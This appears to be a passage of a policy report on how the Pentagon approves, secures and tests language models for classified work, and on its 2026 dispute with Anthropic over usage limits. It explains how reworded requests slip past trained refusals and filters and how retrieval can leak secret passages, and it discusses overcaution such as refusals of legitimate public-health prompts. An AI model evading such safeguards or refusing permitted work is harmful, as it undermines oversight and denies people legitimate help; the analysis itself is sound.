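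The authorising official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and sign the ATO. A contractor may carry out the assessment, but only a government official may make this decision. Some of these officials are responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a handful of staff. If the official does not answer, the model stays off the network. This conservative default is also safest for the official, whom the law holds responsible for breaches but not for delays. In the terms of the earlier rule, the official has a personal reason to count the loss from an error, *L*, but not the loss from delay, *d*, and so would keep asking for checks long after they had stopped being worthwhile.

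An ATO can last up to three years, but many expire after one. During that time, the headquarters is supposed to monitor its controls continuously and report changes. Continuous monitoring has been a formal requirement since 2014, but Carroll found that organisations rarely achieve it and that officials tend to look at a system again only when its ATO is about to expire. A "significant" change requires a new review before the ATO expires, but the rules do not define "significant" precisely. A new version of the language model may answer thousands of questions differently even if its name and controls stay the same.

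### Impact levels and isolation

The Pentagon gives each cloud service an impact level based on the information it may hold. Officials merged level 1 into level 2 and level 3 into level 4.

| Impact level | Information it may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other material of low sensitivity |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as personnel records |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that on national security systems |
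| 6 | Secret information |
| 7 | Usually understood as information classified above secret |

The choice between levels 4 and 5 depends partly on whether a commander considers the system critical to a military mission, and commanders tend to see their own systems as critical. Level 5 costs more, but teams often choose it early because moving up from level 4 partway through a project is disruptive. The headquarters in the example needs level 6 because its reports are secret.

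A network at level 6 is isolated from the public internet, which makes attacks from outside much harder but also prevents the supplier from updating the model remotely. Engineers have to bring each new version onto the network, scan it, test it with the headquarters' other software and install it. If the supplier releases a version every two months and each approval takes six months, three newer versions will be out by the time analysts get the one the headquarters asked for. The older version may lack security fixes as well as features. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that slow approval "can actually hinder our ability to provide more secure architectures" on government networks.

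The records of questions and answers also have to stay on the isolated network, because the analysts' questions can be as secret as the reports. A question about one bridge, for example, may reveal a planned attack. The supplier therefore sees only what cleared staff report, and may not learn of a failure or of a use that its contract forbids. With a public chatbot, it can notice a rise in complaints after an update and withdraw the update within hours.

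Isolation also doesn't protect the reports from insiders. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, argued on Federal News Network that an administrator with ordinary access to a server may be able to read what a model is processing in its memory. Some processors can keep that memory encrypted and issue a signed record of which software was running. Fortanix sells this kind of security, but the argument holds regardless. For an authorising official, a signed record from the chip is better evidence than a document promising that the right software would run. The record still can't show that an analyst with permission to read the answers will keep them secret.

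### A search that reveals too much

A separate search program finds relevant passages in the intelligence reports and gives them to the headquarters' model along with the question, because the model has not learned the reports' contents. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. To prepare, the program splits the reports into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then converts the question the same way and picks the passages that match most closely.

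Suppose the headquarters then adds top secret reports to the search, although some of its analysts have only a secret clearance. One of these analysts asks when a certain bridge will reopen. The closest match is a top secret report based on an enemy commander's telephone calls, and the model answers that the bridge will probably reopen on 14 March. The analyst never sees the report, but the date alone may reveal that someone was listening. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions described this kind of leak in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* and pointed out that a neat summary can itself be a data spill.

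To keep the model from revealing passages an analyst isn't allowed to read, engineers label every passage with its classification, its source and the groups allowed to read it. The search program compares these labels with the analyst's permissions and drops forbidden passages before the model receives anything, because a cleverly worded question might extract a passage even if the model had been instructed to keep it secret. By default, the program should withhold unlabelled passages from everyone until someone labels them. The system should also log who asked what, which passages it retrieved and which filters it applied, so that investigators can trace a leak.

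Separate indexes for each classification level are safer than a single index when a filter fails, because a program that searches only secret reports cannot return a top secret one. Wilcom nevertheless prefers one index of all documents with strict filters, because separate indexes duplicate data and lose context. A single index relies on correct labels. If one passage in 10,000 has too low a label, an index of five million contains 500 passages that the filter will let through. The search program selects passages by relevance, so it will deliver these to the people most interested in them.

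Document filters miss two other kinds of leak. If engineers train the model on top secret reports, the contents become part of the model, and no filter can withhold them from an analyst who lacks the clearance. The model can also combine several secret facts into a conclusion that the government would classify at a higher level, even though the analyst was allowed to see each fact. Someone would have to review the model's answers as well as the documents to catch that.

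### A secure model can still be wrong

A model can meet every security control and still give a planner a wrong answer, such as that a bridge with a 30-tonne limit can carry a 60-tonne tank. The controls protect information from people who might read, alter or destroy it. Test and evaluation measures whether the model's answers are right for the mission.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) explains that a Pentagon test manual requires the government to test AI with data independent of the contractor's training data. Otherwise a model could score well by repeating answers it had already seen. For the headquarters, testers might write 400 questions about old events whose outcomes analysts have since confirmed. Some questions should have no answer in the reports, to check whether the model invents one. Others should rely on reports that contradict each other, are out of date or came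 from an enemy trying to deceive.

If the model gets 380 of the 400 right, a score of 95 per cent, its true rate on questions of this kind probably lies between about 92 and 97 per cent. That range may be narrow enough for a first decision, but it is too wide for comparing the model with its next version. A fall from 95 to 94 per cent would mean ten more wrong answers in every thousand, and to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it, testers would need about 8,000 questions for each version, or fewer if both versions answered the same ones.

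An average score can hide the most serious errors because it counts a wrong date for a meeting the same as a wrong location for a hospital. Testers also need to watch how analysts use the model. Analysts may catch many of its mistakes if they check the references, but if they copy its answers into a briefing because it is usually right, the mistakes will reach the commander.

The armed services have no common standard for how much of this evidence is enough. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, gives the example of the Navy adapting a model for ships' turbines that the Air Force has already certified for monitoring aircraft engines. Navy testers would not have to accept the Air Force's evidence or even read it. Some retesting is sensible because a ship is a different environment. But each service also sets its own rules on sample sizes, statistical methods and tests against deliberate attacks,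 so two similar models can be tested very differently. Cuts to the Pentagon's independent test office leave fewer people to notice these differences.

### The methods due in October

The June 2026 memorandum was meant to fill some of these gaps. The standard test methods that the White House ordered were due by 3 October. By the same date, the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the NSA were to write a joint strategy on AI risk, with guidance setting baseline security practices. White House officials were to review both before publication.

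No public version of either document had been found by early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because the documents could be under review or classified.

On 20 October the NSA (2026) and several other agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their users' intent, such as by moving sensitive data or breaking into other systems. The practices also cover incidents during testing. They would help testers contain a dangerous model, but they don't cover how to test whether a model's answers are accurate, and the NSA did not present them as the methods Trump had ordered.

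The agency is well placed to write those methods. A June 2026 policy named the agency's director as national manager for national security systems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*). *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing companies' models, though the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former AI officer, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that a standard "is only as good as the means to verify it". As far as outsiders can tell, the memorandum's standard of reliable, robust, steerable and controllable AI still lacks those means.

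Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions than for test methods. If the questions were public, a supplier could train a model to pass them, and an enemy could learn where the model is weak. A supplier who knows only the method, such as the kinds of error testers count and the number of questions they ask, still has to build a better model to do well. Carroll makes a similar argument for publishing the most important security controls, comparing them to encryption, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret.

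### How long approval takes

Nobody outside the government can say how long an ATO normally takes, and perhaps nobody inside can either. Carroll looked for official figures in public and internal government records and found no benchmark for the whole process or for any stage of it. The available estimates differ widely:

- FedTech (2025) cites a working group's estimate of six months to three years for a first ATO, with delays that sometimes add more than $1.5 million to the cost of a system.
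- Courtney puts the usual time in all three services at three to six months or longer.
- A cybersecurity firm told Carroll that its own projects had taken up to 36 months, in a survey of 20.

These figures need not conflict, since a programme manager may count from when the contract is signed and an authorising official from when a complete file arrives. Most of the delay for a newcomer seems to come early, while the team is looking for an official and finding out what that official wants.

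All of the estimates far exceed the Pentagon's target. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the latest AI models be ready for deployment within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could not waive the federal law behind the ATO process, but it could lift many of the Pentagon's own rules for getting an ATO. As Courtney points out, it deals with obstacles one by one after they arise, so it does not give the next model a faster route.

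Continuous authorisation is a more lasting way to save time. The official approves the process by which developers write, test and release a program, rather than one fixed version of it. Updates that pass the automated tests can then go out without a new ATO. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, began working this way in 2018, and in 2024 the Pentagon set criteria for all its organisations. The criteria require constant monitoring of controls, active defence against attacks and secure development practices. A team still needs a first ATO, so the method does little to help a new supplier.

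It also suits ordinary software better than language models. When developers change one function of a mapping program, automated tests can check that function and the parts that depend on it. Retraining a language model may change its answers on any subject, including subjects that nobody thought to test. The headquarters could safely approve security fixes to the surrounding software automatically, while requiring a new evaluation for each new version of the model.

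An official can also save time by reusing another official's approval, which is called reciprocity. If the Air Force has assessed the model, the Army should not have to start again. But Carroll found that officials ask for different controls and documents, and that some never learn that a usable assessment exists. An official who reuses an approval can also be blamed for a breach despite having no control over the checks. If the reports include intelligence from especially sensitive sources, the headquarters needs a further ATO from the intelligence agencies, which have their own rules.

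Congress has tried to change the incentives. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set deadlines for its ATOs, give written reasons for delays, provide a way to appeal and set up an escalation chain for stalled approvals. The Pentagon must also report to Congress twice a year on its decisions. Making officials explain delays may be more effective than urging them again to hurry. The requirements do not cover the intelligence agencies' own authorising officials.

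In 2025 Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, said she was "blowing up the RMF", the risk management framework. That September the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct built on ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring, reuse and a focus on the most critical controls. The old steps remained in use, and almost a year later Carroll judged the construct too new to assess. She doubted that it would do much for suppliers seeking their first approval.

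The newest rules, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September 2026. They apply to nearly all Pentagon software beyond the research and prototype stage, including software on its secret networks. They make reusing existing software the first choice. They also require operational testers to plan their tests early and to accept validated results from automated tests if these are realistic enough. The developer, the tester and the authorising official could then use the same set of results, where each might previously have asked for their own.

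The same instruction sets rules for AI, described in Harper's *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (2026). Military organisations must set requirements for the risks of each use of AI, verify before deployment that it performs well enough, and keep monitoring it afterwards. They must treat code written by AI as "unverified input", and a person must approve any change that AI makes to functions critical for security or safety. The performance rule partly addresses the risk that the headquarters' model is secure but inaccurate. However, each organisation decides what performance is good enough, so the rule does not create the common standard that Courtney found missing.

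### When delay is the greater risk

The strongest evidence for faster approval in Carroll's study is an account by a former intelligence officer, who believed that faulty software had led to civilian deaths. Fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf waiting to go through the ATO process". This is one person's account, and Carroll writes only that the deaths may have been preventable. But the mechanism is plausible, and holding back an update is not always cautious, because a system already in use keeps running with its known fault until the update is installed.

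Hegseth takes the argument much further in his January memorandum, asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That cannot be right as a general rule, because the balance depends on the system. Suppose a fault in approved software causes an expected loss of 10 a month, and reviewing the fix takes five months, so the delay causes an expected loss of 50. There is a 1 per cent chance that the fix creates a vulnerability in the network, and the review would catch half of such vulnerabilities. If a breach would cause a loss of 1,000, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5, and the headquarters should install the fix at once. If a breach would cause a loss of 20,000, the review prevents an expected loss of 100 and is worth the wait.

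One argument for the approval process is that a leak of secrets is permanent. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, once recommended skipping compliance work before approval. Carroll, a critic of the present system, rejected the idea because financial penalties cannot undo the damage after an unassessed system has exposed sensitive data. She would keep the first assessment and make approvals valid across the services, with exceptions for systems such as those that control nuclear weapons. She would also have AI continuously test approved systems by attacking them.

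Her criticism of the assessments is as important as her figures on delay. An assessor who completes a checklist without understanding the model catches few errors, so the review can be slow and still provide little protection. Cutting the waiting time would sacrifice little protection, but it would not make the model safer. The headquarters would gain more if an assessor spent a week trying to make the model reveal a top secret passage than if the model spent six months in a queue.

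### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's largest deployment of language models, GenAI.mil, is on a less sensitive network than the one in the example. The website gives staff access to commercial models, and it opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The Department of War certified the site's tools for controlled unclassified information at impact level 5, so staff may use them for a contract or a personnel file, but not for secret intelligence reports.

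OpenAI's ChatGPT took longer to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In June the company expected to start in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026), but staff got access to it and xAI's Grok only on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that months of security testing came first, although contracts and engineering may also have taken some of the time. The wait was far longer than 30 days, even though the system was for unclassified work and OpenAI was a leading supplier with the Pentagon's support.

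Use of the site has grown quickly. In June 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, put the number of users at 1.5 million, up from 80,000 users of AI in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). By the end of August, the site had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million (Fortune, 2026). In September, an official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, 2026). About half a million of them were "power users" (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward*, 2026).

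The starting figure may exaggerate the growth. An earlier military chatbot called NIPRGPT had about 700,000 users before it closed at the end of 2025, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Michael may have been counting only people who used AI regularly. NIPRGPT is also a warning about reusing approvals, because the Army blocked it over cybersecurity and data governance concerns while staff elsewhere in the Pentagon kept using it.

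CamoGPT, another military chatbot, can already process classified information on SIPRNet, the Pentagon's main network for secret information. The eight companies that reached agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026 are to deploy their products at impact levels 6 and 7. Approval at level 5 does not carry over to these levels, so a model that millions of people use on GenAI.mil has to go through the approval steps again.

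The user numbers also do not measure how good the answers are. If two million people each asked ten questions a week and the models got 1 per cent wrong, there would be 200,000 wrong answers a week. In routine office work, most of those would probably do little harm, and many users would notice them. The same error rate could be unacceptable for an analyst summarising secret reports, who may have no time to check the answers and no other source to check them against.

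## Who sets the limits on use: the Pentagon, Anthropic and OpenAI

An ATO lets a model run on a secret network, but the supplier's contract may still forbid some of the uses people there want. In January 2026 the Pentagon stopped accepting such limits. That led to a conflict with Anthropic, whose language model it relied on for classified work.

### Two refusals

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of versions for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top secret projects, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's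 terms for these users were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The bans became a problem in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

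Anthropic gave different reasons for its two refusals. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given what a mistake might do. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael for three months and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

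Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. If Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 pm on 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

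Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth ordered the supply chain label and forbade any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day.

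### One label under two laws

Hegseth formally applied the label on 3 March, under two laws that Congress wrote to keep compromised products, such as a router containing code hidden by a foreign manufacturer, out of government systems. His main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, who argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

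On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differed:

| | Law codified at 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may "sabotage" or otherwise "subvert" a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function |
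| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that officials had skipped checks required for the designation. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. Lin set aside the designation. She also set aside the ban on doing business with Anthropic, which government lawyers conceded had no basis in the statute, and blocked Trump's government-wide order.

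The appeals court's majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. In Judge Gregory Katsas's words, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority counted that as manipulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the verbs listed beside "manipulate", such as "sabotage", implied deception, and that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

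Her objection is serious because every company that trains a model shapes its behaviour. On the majority's reading, the definition hardly distinguishes Anthropic from the suppliers that replaced it, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how a defense secretary chooses to use the power. The majority did not object to Lin's reading of the narrower law, but disagreed with her about motive. It found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what the company said about AI policy.

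The designation under the 2018 law therefore still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

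Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not put Claude back on the Pentagon's networks. Lin stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers. The lawsuits concern what the Pentagon may do to a company that refuses its terms, and will not settle who should set them.

### Moving the secret work

The Pentagon's chief information officer gave its organisations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven targeting software had switched months earlier, and he expected the rest to move by the end of September. By early December, no public confirmation that the move was complete had emerged.

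Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, whatever one thought of the dispute. Having several makes it easier to replace one that falls behind or whose supplier drops out, but replacement still isn't safe, because a new model makes new mistakes. Suppose the old and new models each get 20 of 400 test questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. On average, only one of the new model's errors will be on a question the old model also got wrong. The other 19 will be on questions the old model answered correctly, where analysts have learned to trust it. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, but neither remark is evidence about accuracy.

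Meanwhile, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model for finding weaknesses in software, and news outlets later reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying it. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

### Five ways to enforce a limit

Suppose an analyst has phone location data that the government bought from a data broker, and asks a model to list everyone who attended a protest outside an army base. A supplier that wants to prevent this has five main tools.

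| Safeguard | Who or what triggers it | Who can override it | If the link to the supplier is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual ban | The supplier, if it learns of a breach | Users, by ignoring it | The ban still applies, but the supplier is even less likely to hear of a breach |
| Model trained to refuse | The model, from the wording of a request | Users who reword the request; the supplier, in a new version | It works as before, mistakes included |
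| Classifiers run by the supplier | Software, at a threshold the supplier sets | The supplier, or the government if the contract allows | Classifiers on the supplier's computers stop; copies on the secret network run without updates |
| Cloud-only deployment | Nobody, because it always applies | The supplier, by agreeing to put the model on other devices | Users who reach the model through that link lose it |
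| Cleared supplier staff | An employee who notices misuse | The government, by withholding access | Staff on site can still object, but cannot consult the company |

Anthropic relied on a contractual ban, which the analyst could break by typing the request. Anthropic could not see what people asked Claude Gov, and it could not shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. It would have had to hear about the breach from someone with a clearance, who might not be free to tell the company.

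A refusal learned in training works without a connection to the supplier, because it is part of the model. But the model can judge only the text it receives. If the analyst asks which device numbers were inside a certain rectangular area on Saturday afternoon, little in the request suggests that the devices belong to Americans or that there was a protest. Trained refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. A corrected version would need network approval before it could be used on a secret network.

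A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers for signs of forbidden use. Forbidden requests are rare, so most of the requests it flags may be legitimate. For example, a classifier might catch 90 per cent of forbidden requests and wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 legitimate ones. If users made a million requests a week and ten were forbidden, it would flag nine of the ten along with about 1,000 legitimate requests. If it blocked everything it flagged, about 1,000 legitimate tasks would fail. If it only reported them, someone with a clearance would have to read all those secret requests to find the nine. The classifier on Claude Gov only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see, and it could not block anything.

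Keeping the model in a data centre is a safeguard aimed at weapons, and it would not hinder the analyst, who uses the model there anyway. The loitering munition in the earlier example searches for targets when its radio link has failed, so it could not use a model that exists only in the cloud. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI goes further and concludes that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning a model on the device. That is true of the munition with the failed link but not of every weapon, because a model in a data centre could choose a target and send its coordinates to a drone while the link works. Under the American definition, the drone would still be autonomous if no operator stepped in, wherever the software ran.

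OpenAI also describes its cleared engineers and researchers as "in the loop". For weapons, that phrase means that a person approves each action, but the published terms do not have these staff approve individual requests. They might notice that a unit keeps asking about protests, if the Pentagon gives them access to that unit's work. If they object, they can explain why only to colleagues who are also cleared.

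### What OpenAI's contract forbids

OpenAI lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The clauses it published are narrower. They allow the Pentagon to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and add restrictions, most of which repeat rules that already applied.

The weapons clause bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 has no general rule that a person must approve each attack, and where no other rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing. The ban on high-stakes decisions similarly covers only decisions that already need a person's approval. Another sentence requires rigorous testing under the 2023 version of the directive, which was already binding.

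OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the laws and policies on weapons and surveillance "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen its limits. This is a reasonable reading of the testing clause, which cites the directive with its date, and could keep the testing requirement in force even if the Pentagon drops it from the revised directive. But the clause on human control refers to policy in general, without a date, which makes OpenAI's reading doubtful there. If the Pentagon changed that policy, its lawyers could argue that the restriction had changed with it.

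The original surveillance clause was also weak. It ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information under existing law, so a programme with some constraint might pass. On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger wording, under which the system "shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of Americans at home. The Pentagon accepts that this covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought commercially. Agencies have bought such data without the warrants they would often need to demand it from a phone company, so here the contract probably forbids something the law allows. The analyst's list of protesters looks like a clear breach of the new wording.

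Even so, the new wording begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could read as limiting the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. The word "intentionally" also leaves room for interpretation. If an analyst searches the same file for a foreign agent's contacts and the model also returns results on 3,000 Americans, the Pentagon could call the result accidental. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. That may be the firmest limit, because it depends on who the user is and nobody has to interpret the word "surveillance".

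OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to end the contract, but it would first have to know about the breach. This is why it relies so heavily on its technical measures. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and says it can verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines.

Anthropic had the stricter ban but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but kept software that could, in principle, block a lawful request. If that software blocked a lawful request during an operation, the Pentagon would face the problem it accused Anthropic of threatening to cause. The published clauses do not settle whose view would prevail.

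### Google's terms

Google reached its agreement for classified work in late April 2026, and its contract is known only through press reports. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, citing The Information, reports that under the agreement, autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of people at home both need "appropriate human oversight and control", and that the system "should not be used" for either without it. The restriction on weapons also covers choosing targets, which makes it broader than OpenAI's weapons clause. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and nobody has defined "appropriate". The sentence can also be read to allow domestic mass surveillance with human oversight.

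Google also has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts these terms with OpenAI's control over its own safety software. Under Google's reported terms, the Pentagon could ask Google to change a filter that blocked the list of protesters. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

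Turner's criticism is largely right about the restrictions, but Google's arrangement has one practical advantage. If a filter wrongly blocks requests about treating nerve agent casualties, the Pentagon can insist that Google correct it, whereas an OpenAI customer may have to persuade the company to do so. By early May, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

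### Who should decide

The Pentagon's argument starts from accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The maker of an artillery shell does not choose where gunners aim it. A supplier that limits lawful uses imposes its own judgement on how an elected government uses its forces, and the terms of those limits have no agreed boundary. An officer unsure whether a task counts as "mass surveillance" may hesitate over work that Congress has allowed. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Even if the company always agreed, the call would take time and might go unanswered.

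A model also differs from a shell because its maker keeps replacing it. As Katsas put it, the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will need later versions, any of which could refuse a task the previous one performed. The Pentagon tests each version first, but a test may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare wartime conditions. The majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and ruining an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when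 an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was deployed, which contradicts the claim that the company could switch it off during a battle. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That risk is real, but it exists with every supplier of a model whose workings nobody fully understands.

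Anthropic argues that it knows how its model fails. It tests Claude on far more tasks than any one military unit does, and it judged that the model would make too many mistakes in choosing whom to kill. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that the company had never objected to a particular operation. On this view, the ban on autonomous warfare resembles a load limit on a crane. The manufacturer declines to supply the crane for weights that it thinks will topple it, but the customer still decides what to build.

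The surveillance ban has a different rationale. Phone locations, purchases and social media posts were always revealing, but nobody had enough analysts to go through them for a whole population. That shortage protected people, so Congress never had to write the protection into law. Using a model to do the analysis removes that protection without breaking any law, and legislation to replace it could take years. Anthropic did not want to supply the tool in the meantime and was willing to lose the contract.

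The two disputes need different solutions. The dispute about weapons is partly about the error rate, *p*. With the opening section's values of *L* = 1000 and *B* = 50, acting is better than holding as long as *p* is below about 4.8 per cent. If Anthropic expects Claude to choose wrongly 10 per cent of the time and the Pentagon expects 2 per cent, they will disagree about the weapon even if they agree on everything else, and realistic trials could show who is right. A permanent ban would be hard to defend if the trials found an error rate of 1 per cent, as would a demand for unrestricted use if they found 10 per cent. Neither side has published such trials.

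Testing a model's accuracy cannot settle the dispute about surveillance, because a model that listed every protester without a mistake would make Anthropic's concern worse. The Pentagon has the better argument about who should have the final say, because people cannot vote a company out. But until Congress passes a law about this kind of analysis, allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the agency that wants to do the analysis, not to voters.

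### Control of the system and the meaning of "lawful"

Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, addressed the Pentagon's fear of losing a tool in wartime. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House also told the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. This also applies to subcontractors, so selling through another firm's platform, as Anthropic did, does not exempt a company.

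Agency heads may make exceptions where national security requires them, for example to test a product or keep an important mission going. Each exception lasts at most a year, and the agency head must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. The one-year limit makes this waiver stricter than the one for autonomous weapons, which has no expiry date. But the memorandum does not require agencies to tell Congress about these exceptions.

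Of the five safeguards, OpenAI's classifiers are the hardest to reconcile with the no-disable rule, if the company can update them or block requests without asking. A model trained to refuse seems easier to allow, because the government can test the refusals before accepting that version, and the supplier cannot change them afterwards. Cloud-only deployment is acceptable only if the supplier cannot cut off the service. Cleared staff can stay as long as they cannot stop anything themselves. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it changed its arrangements after June.

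The most disputed case is a ban that exists only in the contract. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Crowell & Moring, interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Officials may well apply it that way, but the wording is narrower. It concerns a company's *capability* to prevent use, and Anthropic's ban gave it no such capability. A supplier could argue that a promise it cannot enforce leaves the government in full control of the system. The government could reply that threatening to sue or withhold the next version is also a way to prevent use.

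The memorandum settles even less about who defines lawful use. The phrase "any lawful use" comes from Hegseth's order, not the memorandum. The memorandum requires agencies to obey the law and forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but names nobody outside the executive branch to decide whether a particular use is lawful. For a secret programme, the government's own lawyers are the first and often the only people to decide. If they concluded that the analyst may list the protesters, a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have no grounds to object, and might never see the lawyers' opinion. Part of the standard is also department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

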